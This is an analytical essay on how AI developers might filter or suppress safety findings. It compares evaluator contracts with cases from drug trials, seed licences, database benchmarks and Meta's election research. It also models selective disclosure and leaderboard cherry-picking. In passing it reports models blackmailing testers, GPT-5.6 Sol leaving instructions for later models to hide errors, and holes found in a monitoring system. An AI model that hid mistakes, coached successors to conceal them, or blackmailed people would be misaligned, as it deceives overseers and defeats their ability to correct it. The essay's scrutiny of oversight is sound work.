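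Finally, someone other than the developer should be able to see the withheld evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion, and they must be free to disagree. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR saw non-public material and said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

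METR had a similar role in November, and it could tell readers that its findings depended on redacted information. But Thezvi quotes METR as saying that in a few cases Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. A second team with the same access could make its own estimate without revealing Anthropic's methods to the public.

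## How does this compare with indirect suppression in other sciences?

Drug makers, seed companies, database firms and social networks have had some control over who could study their products and what researchers could publish. In several of these cases, outsiders later saw the contracts or researchers publicly described the restrictions. The cases therefore show more clearly than most AI cases how a company can keep a finding from the public without openly forbidding its publication.

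### What counts as evidence of suppression?

Sociologists use several concepts for knowledge that is missing because of someone's power or interests. The last column of the table lists the kind of evidence each concept requires.

| Concept | What it explains | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct suppression | Why a particular finding or researcher was silenced | An action against the researcher, and similar people who were left alone |
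| Indirect suppression | Why some people never get the chance to pursue their questions | Who controls jobs, money and access, and whose requests fail |
| Undone science | Why research that outside groups want does not happen | A group that asked for it, and a record of who would not fund or permit it |
| Forbidden knowledge | Why researchers avoid topics they think are too sensitive or dangerous | Researchers' own accounts of what they avoided and why |
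| Manufactured ignorance | Why the public stays unsure about a harm | Documents showing that a company knew more than it said, or paid for research that spread doubt |
| Strategic ignorance | Why an organisation does not find out something it would rather not know | Signs that it noticed the question and chose not to ask |

For direct suppression, Martin proposes a "double standard test". Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher for using an unapproved messaging app to discuss work. Someone applying the test would check whether the developer also fired a salesperson who did the same. Martin would also look for a pattern of action against other critics, though he accepts that nobody can be certain in a given case. He advises assuming that the people responsible are sincere. A security manager may honestly believe that the researcher was a danger to the company and still be suppressing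 dissent.

The double standard test is less useful for contracts. A developer that requires every evaluator to submit its report for approval passes the test because it treats them all alike. A double standard would appear only in how the developer used the clause, for example if it cut unfavourable sentences more often than favourable ones, and outsiders would need the drafts to find that out.

Delborne uses "impedance" to mean any effort to reduce the credibility of a scientist's claim that challenges what most of the field believes. Some impedance is deserved. Health officials, for instance, have good reason to oppose a scientist who denies that condoms help prevent HIV. Impedance becomes suppression only when it breaks the accepted standards of science. Even then, the suppressed claim may be wrong. Researchers into the paranormal often faced double standards when they tried to publish,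 but that unfair treatment isn't evidence that telepathy exists.

Delborne's definition is hard to apply to AI evaluation because the field has few accepted standards to break. OpenAI itself said that embedded evaluations had no standards yet. And if every company in an industry demands a veto over research, the veto becomes normal practice, and a critic can no longer easily call it suppression under this definition. Martin's idea of indirect suppression avoids this problem because it concerns who controls the institutions, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

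### Research that nobody does

The evidence is harder to collect when a study never took place. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes research that campaigners or other civil society groups want but that remains unfunded, unfinished or ignored. One of its case studies examines a dispute over industrial chlorine around North America's Great Lakes, using documents and 27 interviews with regulators, campaigners, chemists and others.

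Regulators and the chemical industry tested chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricted those they could show were harmful. Greenpeace and a US-Canadian advisory commission replied that nobody could ever finish this work, because there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of such substances, including by-products. They wanted governments to presume that the whole class was dangerous, and industry to develop alternatives without chlorine. Industry had spent decades developing chlorine products, and the regulators' one-at-a-time approach gave companies little reason to research alternatives, even without a ban on that research.

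Testing AI models one at a time, shortly before release, could have a similar effect. An evaluator might establish that a new model hides its mistakes without anyone studying why several generations of models do this. METR had wanted investigations to cover whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, but OpenAI's agreement for the Hugging Face investigation left that question out.

Frickel and colleagues explored the idea of undone science but did not measure how common it is. Three of their four cases concern health or the environment, and they say they cannot tell how far the idea applies elsewhere. They also acknowledge that people disagree about which gaps matter. A company or a research community may think a study is dangerous or a waste of time even if campaigners want it done.

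A lack of research on a question proves little by itself, since perhaps nobody thought of the question or the work was too difficult. Martin (1999), in *Suppressing Research Data*, defines suppression as an active process, excluding neglect and incompetence. His example of research on nonviolent defence falls outside that definition. Governments spend heavily on weapons research and nothing on technology to support nonviolent defence, such as communications that an invader could not easily control. Few supporters of nonviolent defence had asked for such research, so no one had to turn them down.

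A gap in research can be more informative when compared with the research that is plentiful. According to *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, gaps in research on a product's risks often exist alongside a much larger body of industry-funded research supporting its safety. This contrast suggests that money and skill were available but went elsewhere, though it doesn't show whether anyone intended the gap.

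The historian Robert Proctor studied companies that benefit from such gaps. Martin summarises Proctor's work on cancer as showing that tobacco, asbestos and drug companies could gain from ignorance in two ways. They could avoid research whose results might be unwelcome, or cite the need for more research as a reason to do nothing. Proctor helped coin the term "agnotology" for the study of how people produce ignorance.

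*The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), by the sociologist Linsey McGoey, examines how organisations benefit from not knowing. If an AI developer never checks whether its training rewards a model for hiding mistakes, it can truthfully say it has no evidence of this. Ordinary carelessness would also leave it without evidence, so a critic needs a sign that someone anticipated the question. Four Meta employees offered such a sign when they gave the US Congress internal documents about child safety. They said that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

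### What researchers say they avoid

Another way to study missing research is to ask the people who might have done it. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Perlis and Merz, 2005) drew on interviews with 41 scientists. Its title refers to knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. CBS News reported that half the scientists felt constrained by formal limits, such as restrictions on federal funding, and even more felt constrained by unspoken rules. Several had avoided experiments on dogs or other higher mammals because they feared animal-rights activists. Merz acknowledged that the effect was hard to measure: "We don't know really what's not being done."

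Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) later examined these experiences more closely in *Forbidden Knowledge*, through 41 interviews with academics. Interviews like these can reveal that scientists avoid a topic, which journals would not show, but they cannot establish how many scientists avoid it.

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) came closer to an estimate by studying a known group of people. In 2003 a Republican congressman tried to cancel five grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected his amendment by two votes. A congressional employee then mistakenly sent the NIH a conservative lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants held by 157 lead researchers. The NIH reviewed and defended all the grants, and nobody lost funding.

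About two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and then invited all 162 people involved in the two episodes to complete a survey. Of the 82 who responded:

- 51% had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from later grant applications;
- 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and another 7% had redesigned studies to make them less controversial;
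- four people had changed jobs or moved abroad, and one of these had left academic research.

The survey had no comparison group, and researchers affected by the episode may have been more willing to respond. Even if none of the 80 nonrespondents had changed anything, about 26% of the whole group would still have removed words and about 9% would have dropped studies. That is a large effect given that nobody lost a grant in the dispute.

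Most of these researchers kept applying to the NIH because they thought only federal grants could pay for studies as large as theirs. Some NIH staff advised them on which words to avoid. One researcher told Kempner that this advice could amount to being asked to do a different project. An AI evaluator that depends on the same few developers for access is in a similar position, and it may think it is being tactful when it softens a phrase.

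The comparison has limits. Politicians had publicly attacked these researchers' work, whereas most evaluators have had no such experience. Some scientists also reacted with defiance. About 10% of the respondents felt pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Delborne describes a related effect called "backfire", in which trying to suppress a dissenter draws more attention to them. The biologist Ignacio Chapela, who had questioned the safety of genetically modified crops, attracted more than 500 people to an event about the attacks on him and his colleagues. Apollo Research's public complaint about OpenAI in December 2026 also brought the issue more attention, but Apollo still needed OpenAI's cooperation when it complained.

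### Drug companies' vetoes

Contracts are stronger evidence of what a company could do than recollections are. In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) compared the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 drug-company trials in Denmark with the articles that later reported the trials' results. An ethics committee had approved the protocols in 1994 and 1995.

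Forty of the 44 protocols limited the investigators' right to publish. In 22 of them, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these limits, so a doctor reading one could not have known that the drug's maker might have had the power to stop it.

The study counted veto clauses, not blocked articles, so a company could hold a veto in every trial and never use it. A case in which the results threatened the sponsor helps show what a veto can do.

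In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a best-selling thyroid drug, hired Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions. Under the contract, she could not publish the results without the company's written consent. Boots, a British company, soon took over the drug. Dong tested all four products in 22 patients and finished in 1990. She found them equivalent, so patients could switch to a cheaper one.

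Boots spent years attacking the study as badly flawed. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted Dong's article after peer review, but she withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before publication. Boots had threatened legal action, and the university had told her it would not defend her. Researchers at Boots published their own analysis of her data and reached the opposite conclusion. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dispute in 1996, and Dong's article appeared in April 1997. By its authors' estimate, switching to the cheaper products could have saved US patients about $356 million a year.

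The closest AI practice is OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports on models such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's position resembles that of the investigators in the 22 Danish trials whose sponsor had to approve the text or owned the data. But METR told readers about OpenAI's right, whereas the Danish articles did not disclose the sponsor's. Epoch AI was closer to the Danish cases in November 2024, when it announced FrontierMath but was not free to mention OpenAI's involvement.

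The Danish study would be hard to repeat for AI. Drug companies had to submit their protocols to an ethics committee, whose files gave researchers a complete set of documents to sample. AI evaluators do not have to file their contracts with anyone, so outsiders learn the terms mostly from evaluators who were free to describe them and chose to. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether contracts that forbid evaluators from describing the terms are common or rare.

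Boots's conduct also shows that an unused veto is not necessarily harmless. When Dong signed, she and the company probably expected a result that would help sell Synthroid, and the clause caused no trouble until the data came in. Under its informal understanding with OpenAI, METR has not yet produced a result as threatening to OpenAI as Dong's was to Boots.

Dong had one advantage over an evaluator testing an unreleased model. All four drugs were on sale, so another team with enough money could have repeated her study without asking Boots. If OpenAI blocked a report on a model that only its staff could use, no other team could repeat the test without OpenAI's help.

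### Licences that forbid tests

A company can also restrict research through its customer licences. Farmers who buy genetically modified seed in the United States usually sign an agreement that protects the company's patents and sets rules for growing the crop. Some of these agreements also banned using the seed for research.

In February 2009, 26 university entomologists who specialised in corn pests complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates crops that produce their own insecticide, that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". They withheld their names because they feared companies would stop giving them seed.

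Some of them then spoke openly to *The New York Times* for its 2009 article *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*. Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota had permission from three companies to compare how well their corn resisted rootworms. After a year, one of them, Syngenta, withdrew its permission, and the study had to stop. Syngenta's purchase agreement also prohibited buyers from comparing its seed with a competitor's.

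The entomologists were describing their own difficulties and did not count how many studies companies had refused. Companies permitted some university research and had legitimate reasons to control how people grew their crops. Still, 26 specialists is a lot for such a narrow field, and their choice to stay anonymous supports their claim that they depended on the companies. Seed companies later agreed to loosen the restrictions.

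Like these agreements, AI developers' terms of service require customers to give up some freedom to test the product. The restrictions on AI are usually narrower. A researcher is allowed to ask a public model to repair 200 programs, count the hidden mistakes and publish the total. Seed buyers could not legally plant even one experimental row. AI terms become a serious obstacle mainly when a test requires prohibited requests. Ostlie's experience is closer to that of invited evaluators, whose access a developer can end between one model and the next.

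Database companies went further and restricted what customers could publish. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped develop standard speed tests for database programs. Oracle's program did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called his department head and demanded that the university fire him. The university kept him. Oracle then added a term to its licence that banned customers from publishing test results without its permission. Other database companies copied it, and programmers still call this kind of term a "DeWitt clause".

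This case includes both direct and indirect suppression. Ellison's telephone call, if DeWitt remembered it correctly, was a failed attempt at direct suppression. The licence clause was quieter and worked much better, because it applied to everyone without further angry calls from managers. It covered competent tests too. A company could defend the clause by saying that inexperienced testers often misconfigure complicated programs and then publish misleading numbers, but that would be a reason to publish a correction.

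The large AI developers have not generally imposed a DeWitt clause on their public models. Outsiders regularly publish comparisons of these models, and developers advertise the ones they win. AI customers have more freedom to publish about released products than database customers had in the 1980s. The resemblance is limited to unreleased models, whose outputs OpenAI's contracts with evaluators treat as confidential.

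### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta's research on the 2020 US election is the closest parallel to embedded assessment, because outside academics worked with a company's own data and staff. They studied how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political views and behaviour. Meta ran experiments on consenting users, for instance paying some to stop using Facebook or changing what appeared in their feeds.

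Meta gave the academics considerable protection. It did not pay them, they registered their plans in advance, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and text. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy in *Independence by Permission* (2023). But he did not want future projects to copy the arrangement, because the researchers were independent only to the extent that Meta allowed. Meta's staff knew what data existed and how its systems worked, so the academics could miss important questions without realizing it.

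*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) is much more critical. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the two academics who led the project already had ties to Meta, that they could choose only colleagues who had worked with Meta on an earlier data project, and that Meta had to approve every experimental design. They also accuse Meta of changing the conditions of one study without saying so. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the academics were studying its feed. They compare this to fitting filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Because the published article did not disclose the measures, the journal's editors and reviewers could not take them into account.

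An AI evaluator faces the same danger if a developer strengthens its monitoring only during an assessment. The evaluator might correctly report that the monitor caught 90 of 100 hidden mistakes, while customers or staff later relied on a version that caught 60 (both figures are invented). The evaluator would need records from before and after the assessment to notice the change.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticize Meta's researchers for using a stricter statistical standard in one of the election experiments than in earlier studies that reported benefits. In the experiment, people who stopped using Facebook voted for Donald Trump less often, an estimated reduction of 2.6%. If leaving Facebook had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). But the researchers had tested many outcomes, which makes a few chance results likely.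 Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so they did not count the result as significant. An earlier study on well-being had used a limit of 0.1, and another on voter turnout had used 0.05 without the stricter correction.

This shows that the choice of method can decide whether a harm appears in the conclusions, but it is weak evidence that Meta chose its methods for that purpose. The well-being study dates from 2010 and the turnout study from 2012. Many scientists adopted stricter statistics in the following decade, after other researchers had failed to repeat many well-known results. The correction was also good practice, and the academics published both figures, so readers could disagree with them. METR similarly published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A developer's staff could have calculated all three in private and published only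 the one they liked.

Outsiders also depend on a company to supply complete data. In Meta's earlier project, Social Science One, researchers waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before learning that the data lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had left these users out deliberately, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against. METR and Redwood Research were in a similar position with OpenAI's Hugging Face transcripts.

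In a newer project, four selected laboratories will receive Meta's data on teenagers' use of its platforms, but the terms prohibit them from requesting the specific content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories may study screen time very well, but they can't check this finding, which would matter most to parents. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a similar gap, because Transluce can review tests of models that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about those models.

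### Are AI companies repeating old methods?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies already use methods that older industries developed to protect profitable products. Without committing fraud, a company can withhold its own research, publish only favourable studies, choose designs that are unlikely to find harm, or fund scientists whose honest work happens to suit it.

They call the last one "industrial selection". Suppose 20 scientists study whether a product is safe, and their preferred methods lead 10 to expect harm and 10 to expect none. The manufacturer gives money and data to the second group and never interferes. After several years, that group has published more articles, won more promotions and begun to review other people's work. The field's research now makes the product look safer, although no scientist has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say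 this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats, when manufacturers funded researchers whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective.

The tobacco industry is the most familiar example of indirect suppression. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The companies also promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, which was sound science that drew attention away from cigarettes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) draws a parallel between tobacco and demands for more evidence before governments regulate AI. It cites Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause, so outsiders could not learn from it. If other developers do the same and then point out that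 there is little evidence of harm, they benefit from a shortage of evidence they helped create.

But a call for more evidence can be sincere even if it resembles the tobacco companies' language. The heads of AI companies have also behaved differently in public. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, whereas Dario Amodei has called for slower AI development because of its risks. However, such warnings tend to be about future models and the whole industry, and a chief executive can give them while his company keeps quiet about a fault in the model it is selling now.

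A more important difference is that researchers could study smokers without any help from tobacco companies. The companies could not prevent the main finding, so they tried to make people doubt it. An AI developer with a closed model has less need to create doubt, because it can refuse access to the model and its records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology research to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. The comparison is exaggerated for a public chatbot, because anyone can ask it questions, but fairly accurate for a model's training records or for a model still in internal use.

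Much of their evidence concerns social media, and some of it is weaker than it looks. They report that Meta had given funding or fellowships to more than a thousand people, while a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its support. This suggests that some recipients failed to disclose the money, but the first figure counts people and the second counts publications, and a recipient may write several articles or none. They also state that Google fired Timnit Gebru for refusing to retract published work, although the paper had not yet been published when she left.

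Their argument applies to AI mainly because of how invited evaluators work. Like Dong, these evaluators may have signed a contract that lets a company block the report. Like the entomologists, they need the company's goodwill for their next project. Like the academics who worked with Meta, they usually cannot check whether the records they receive are complete. These conditions can easily suppress a finding even if nobody at the company intends to.

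The AI companies differ from the older cases in three ways. First, some of their secrecy protects people outside the company. If Dong had published in 1995, Boots would have lost sales, but no patient would have been in danger. A full report on how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could put many people at risk. That risk can justify withholding the method, but rarely the finding itself.

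AI developers have also published damaging findings about themselves. Anthropic reported that its models had blackmailed people in tests, and OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions for later models to hide errors. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research announce that they had found holes in its monitoring system. By contrast, Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a measure against harmful content that failed or made things worse. They suspect that Facebook had tried several measures against hate speech before it published a success. The AI developers' record is better on this point. But a company can publish some bad findings and withhold worse ones, and outsiders do not know how many findings the developers chose from.

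The third difference is that AI researchers can turn to open-weight models, while an entomologist who needed one company's patented corn had no similar alternative. Open weights make it much harder for any one company to stop a whole line of research, but researchers cannot use them to determine whether a particular closed model has a fault.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue convincingly that AI developers have power over research on their unreleased models. Their argument is less convincing for released models, and it does not establish how often developers have used this power to hide a finding. The public record does not appear to contain an AI case like Dong's, in which an outside evaluator completed a damaging report and the company used its contract to block publication for years. If such a contract also forbade the evaluator to mention its terms, the public might never hear of the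 case.

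## How far does the filtering distort the public record?

Selective publication can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments of AI models in a year and find something worrying in 20 of them. If developers and evaluators publish all 80 reassuring results but only 5 of the worrying ones, someone who reads every published result will see that 5 of 85, or about 6%, are worrying, when the true share is 20%.

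Suppose the reader also knows that 100 assessments began, so 15 are missing. The true share of worrying results is between 5%, if all 15 were reassuring, and 20%, if all were worrying. In general, if N assessments began and P were published, W of them worrying, the true share lies between W/N and (W + N − P)/N.

The range is this narrow only because few results are missing. If developers had also left 40 of the reassuring results unpublished for lack of time, the reader would know only that the share was between 5% and 60%. Readers of AI safety results usually don't know how many assessments began, so they can't set a useful upper limit on the share. Even if they knew, they couldn't identify the problems that shallow tests missed, because those assessments would count as reassuring.

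### When silence counts as bad news

Some economists argue that a company gains nothing by hiding bad results, because customers will assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. The buyer knows that the seller knows the number.

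If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Vagueness never raises the price, so the seller might as well give the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

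The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose four developers test how often their models hide mistakes and find rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Everyone knows that all four ran the test, but not who got which result. If all four stay silent, customers will assume the average, 9%, for each. The two best developers can improve on that by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 15% for the other two, so the developer with 10% publishes as well. Only the worst is left, and everyone can infer from its silence that its rate is 20%.

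A law against lying might be enough to get safety findings published if developers faced this pressure, but the argument depends on customers knowing that a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers keep some information from shareholders, even when releasing it would not hurt the business, because shareholders cannot be sure the managers have any to release. Managers announce good news but can withhold bad news, since shareholders may assume that a silent manager has nothing to report.

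The example changes if there are also four developers that never ran the test. Customers know that some companies haven't tested their models, but not which ones, and their best guess for an untested model is 9%. The developers with 1%, 5% and 10% still publish. The one with 20% stays silent, and because customers can't distinguish it from the four that didn't test, they assume an average of about 11% for all five. Its model therefore looks almost twice as safe as it is. With 40 untested models instead of four, the developer with 10% would stay silent too.

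The possibility that a test failed or gave an ambiguous result also makes bad findings easier to withhold. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's product test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is bad can keep quiet, and buyers will think the test may not have worked. AI evaluations are often inconclusive (METR, for example, produced three very different time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol), so this explanation for a developer's silence will often be believable.

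METR's pilot in early 2026 fits Dye's account because a company could withdraw without an announcement. A developer that left after reading a bad private report would have looked the same as one that never took part. Similarly, if a contract forbids an evaluator to mention that the contract exists, the public can't tell a withheld evaluation from one that never happened. By contrast, Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said, so readers know that the evidence exists and can be suspicious of the gap.

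Readers still shouldn't always assume the worst when a developer withholds a finding. Grossman and Milgrom assume that disclosure does no harm in itself, but a developer may be protecting a trade secret or the details of a jailbreak. Their advice to read a vague statement as the worst it could truthfully mean is more widely useful. If a developer reports in a system card that a model hid its mistakes in "fewer than 10% of tasks", and has no evident reason to withhold the exact figure, a sensible reader will assume that it is close to 10%.

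### What a complete record makes possible

Researchers can measure selective publication directly when someone holds all the results. In the United States, a drug company that wants to use a trial to support an application for approval must register it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whatever they are. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a published article on each trial.

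| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen positive results in 48 of them, or 94%. According to the FDA, 51% of the 74 trials were positive.

Missing trials account for only about half of this gap. If companies had left the same 23 trials unpublished but described the others as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 articles, or 73%, would have been positive. Presenting the 11 disappointing trials favourably raised the figure to 94%. A register that listed every AI assessment without its results would therefore reveal only part of the distortion.

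The published articles also made the drugs look more effective than the FDA's data did. The effect was 32% larger on average, and 11% to 69% larger for individual drugs. When Turner and colleagues combined all the data, each drug still did better than a placebo, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

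Nobody can yet repeat this study for AI. No public body appears to hold a complete list of the safety tests that developers and their evaluators begin, or their results. Deciding what belongs on such a list would also be harder than it is for drugs, because a drug trial has a protocol and a planned number of patients, whereas a developer's staff may run the same test on a dozen checkpoints in an afternoon. AI testing has no equivalent of the FDA's reviewers, who judged each antidepressant trial by the outcome its sponsor had chosen in advance.

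The closest AI equivalents compare two versions of a single document, as METR did with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Such a comparison is good evidence about one report, but it can't show how often other public reports understate a problem.

Academic publishing does little to fill the gap. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) points out that AI journals and conferences do not require researchers to register their experiments in advance, and that researchers seldom publish negative results. Journals tend to reject such results, and other researchers have less reason to cite them.

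Publication bias in academia may make models look less safe than they are, because academics treat a failed jailbreak as a negative result. If 20 teams attack a model and only two get past its safeguards, those two will probably write the papers. The public could then see too few of the problems that developers find and too few of the attacks that models resist. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, because they concern different questions. Readers can't learn from a paper about a successful jailbreak, for example, whether a developer's unreleased model hides its mistakes.

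### What companies choose to study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the subjects that companies and universities write about. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a proportional share of the credit.

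They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas where products already in use could cause serious harm or legal trouble, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched.

The difference between companies and universities is small and varies by subject. After the adjustment for authorship, universities had 53 papers on misinformation and companies had 8, although universities published only a little more than twice as many papers overall. On hallucinations and other errors of fact or code, universities had 28 papers and companies had 24, so companies gave this subject about twice as large a share of their papers. Hallucinations are embarrassing for a company that sells a chatbot, so companies were not avoiding every unflattering topic. Companies also devoted 16% of their research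 to safety and reliability in general, compared with 12% for universities.

Strauss and colleagues' method could have missed relevant work. They left out Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, which contain many of the companies' test results. They also relied on particular words to identify papers, so a paper about a model that hides its mistakes would count if its abstract mentioned "reward-hacking" or "coding errors", but probably not if it used "deception" instead.

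A more basic problem is that the study counts only published papers. A company with few papers on persuasion may have blocked them, discouraged staff from writing them, or never had anyone interested in the subject. Universities are also a doubtful standard for comparison, because academics cannot see how people use the companies' products. Even if companies and universities had devoted the same share of their papers to persuasion, both could have published too few.

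Strauss and colleagues also found signs that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The drop there is consistent with the Financial Times' account of stricter publication review, but Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company's shift from pure research towards its Gemini products also contributed.

### Testing many versions and reporting the best

Researchers found more direct evidence of selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, uses the votes to score each model. Developers can also test unreleased models there under temporary names, and those scores do not appear on the public leaderboard.

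Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected records of these contests from January to March 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

A developer can benefit from this even if all its versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, because different visitors would have voted differently, so the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. If 27 equally good versions each had a margin of error of about 20 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

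To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. LMArena also denied that it favoured large companies, saying that any developer could test several versions and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024.

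The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had put into the simulation. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as visitors cast new votes on the released model. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its reputation.

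Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. This should remove most of luck's effect on the final score. The policy still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately, so the public does not learn how the rejected versions scored.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, but the same kind of selection could distort a safety result. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each of which hides its mistakes in 6% of tasks. It tests each version on a different random set of 200 tasks. On average, a version will hide mistakes in 12 tasks, but the luckiest will typically do so in about 6. If the developer releases that version and copies the result into the system card, customers will read that the rate is 3%. The developer could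 correct this by testing the chosen version again on new tasks.

Outsiders could not make that correction, because they would not know how many versions the developer had tried. They would also need to know how similar the versions were, since versions that fail on the same tasks give less chance of a lucky result. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions may call for the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones.

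Yang and Chen calculated how many versions of a model a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being statistically convincing, without guessing how many it had actually tested. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed sets of questions. One model's lead over its neighbour was no longer convincing if its developer had tried three or more versions. Another lead, on a later edition of the leaderboard, remained convincing under every adjustment they reported.

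Of the 394 leads examined on the leaderboard's earlier edition, 391 were too small to be convincing even if nobody had picked the best version. Ordinary noise was a much more common problem there than hidden selection. An evaluator could similarly calculate and report how many unreported attempts it would take to make a reassuring safety test result unconvincing.

### What transparency scores leave out

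Several organisations grade developers on their openness or safety practices, but a good grade does not mean that a developer publishes its worst findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best commitments of all 12 would have scored 54%.

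These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the grading involved judgement and that a company may do more or less than it promises. A developer with a high score could still withhold a serious finding.

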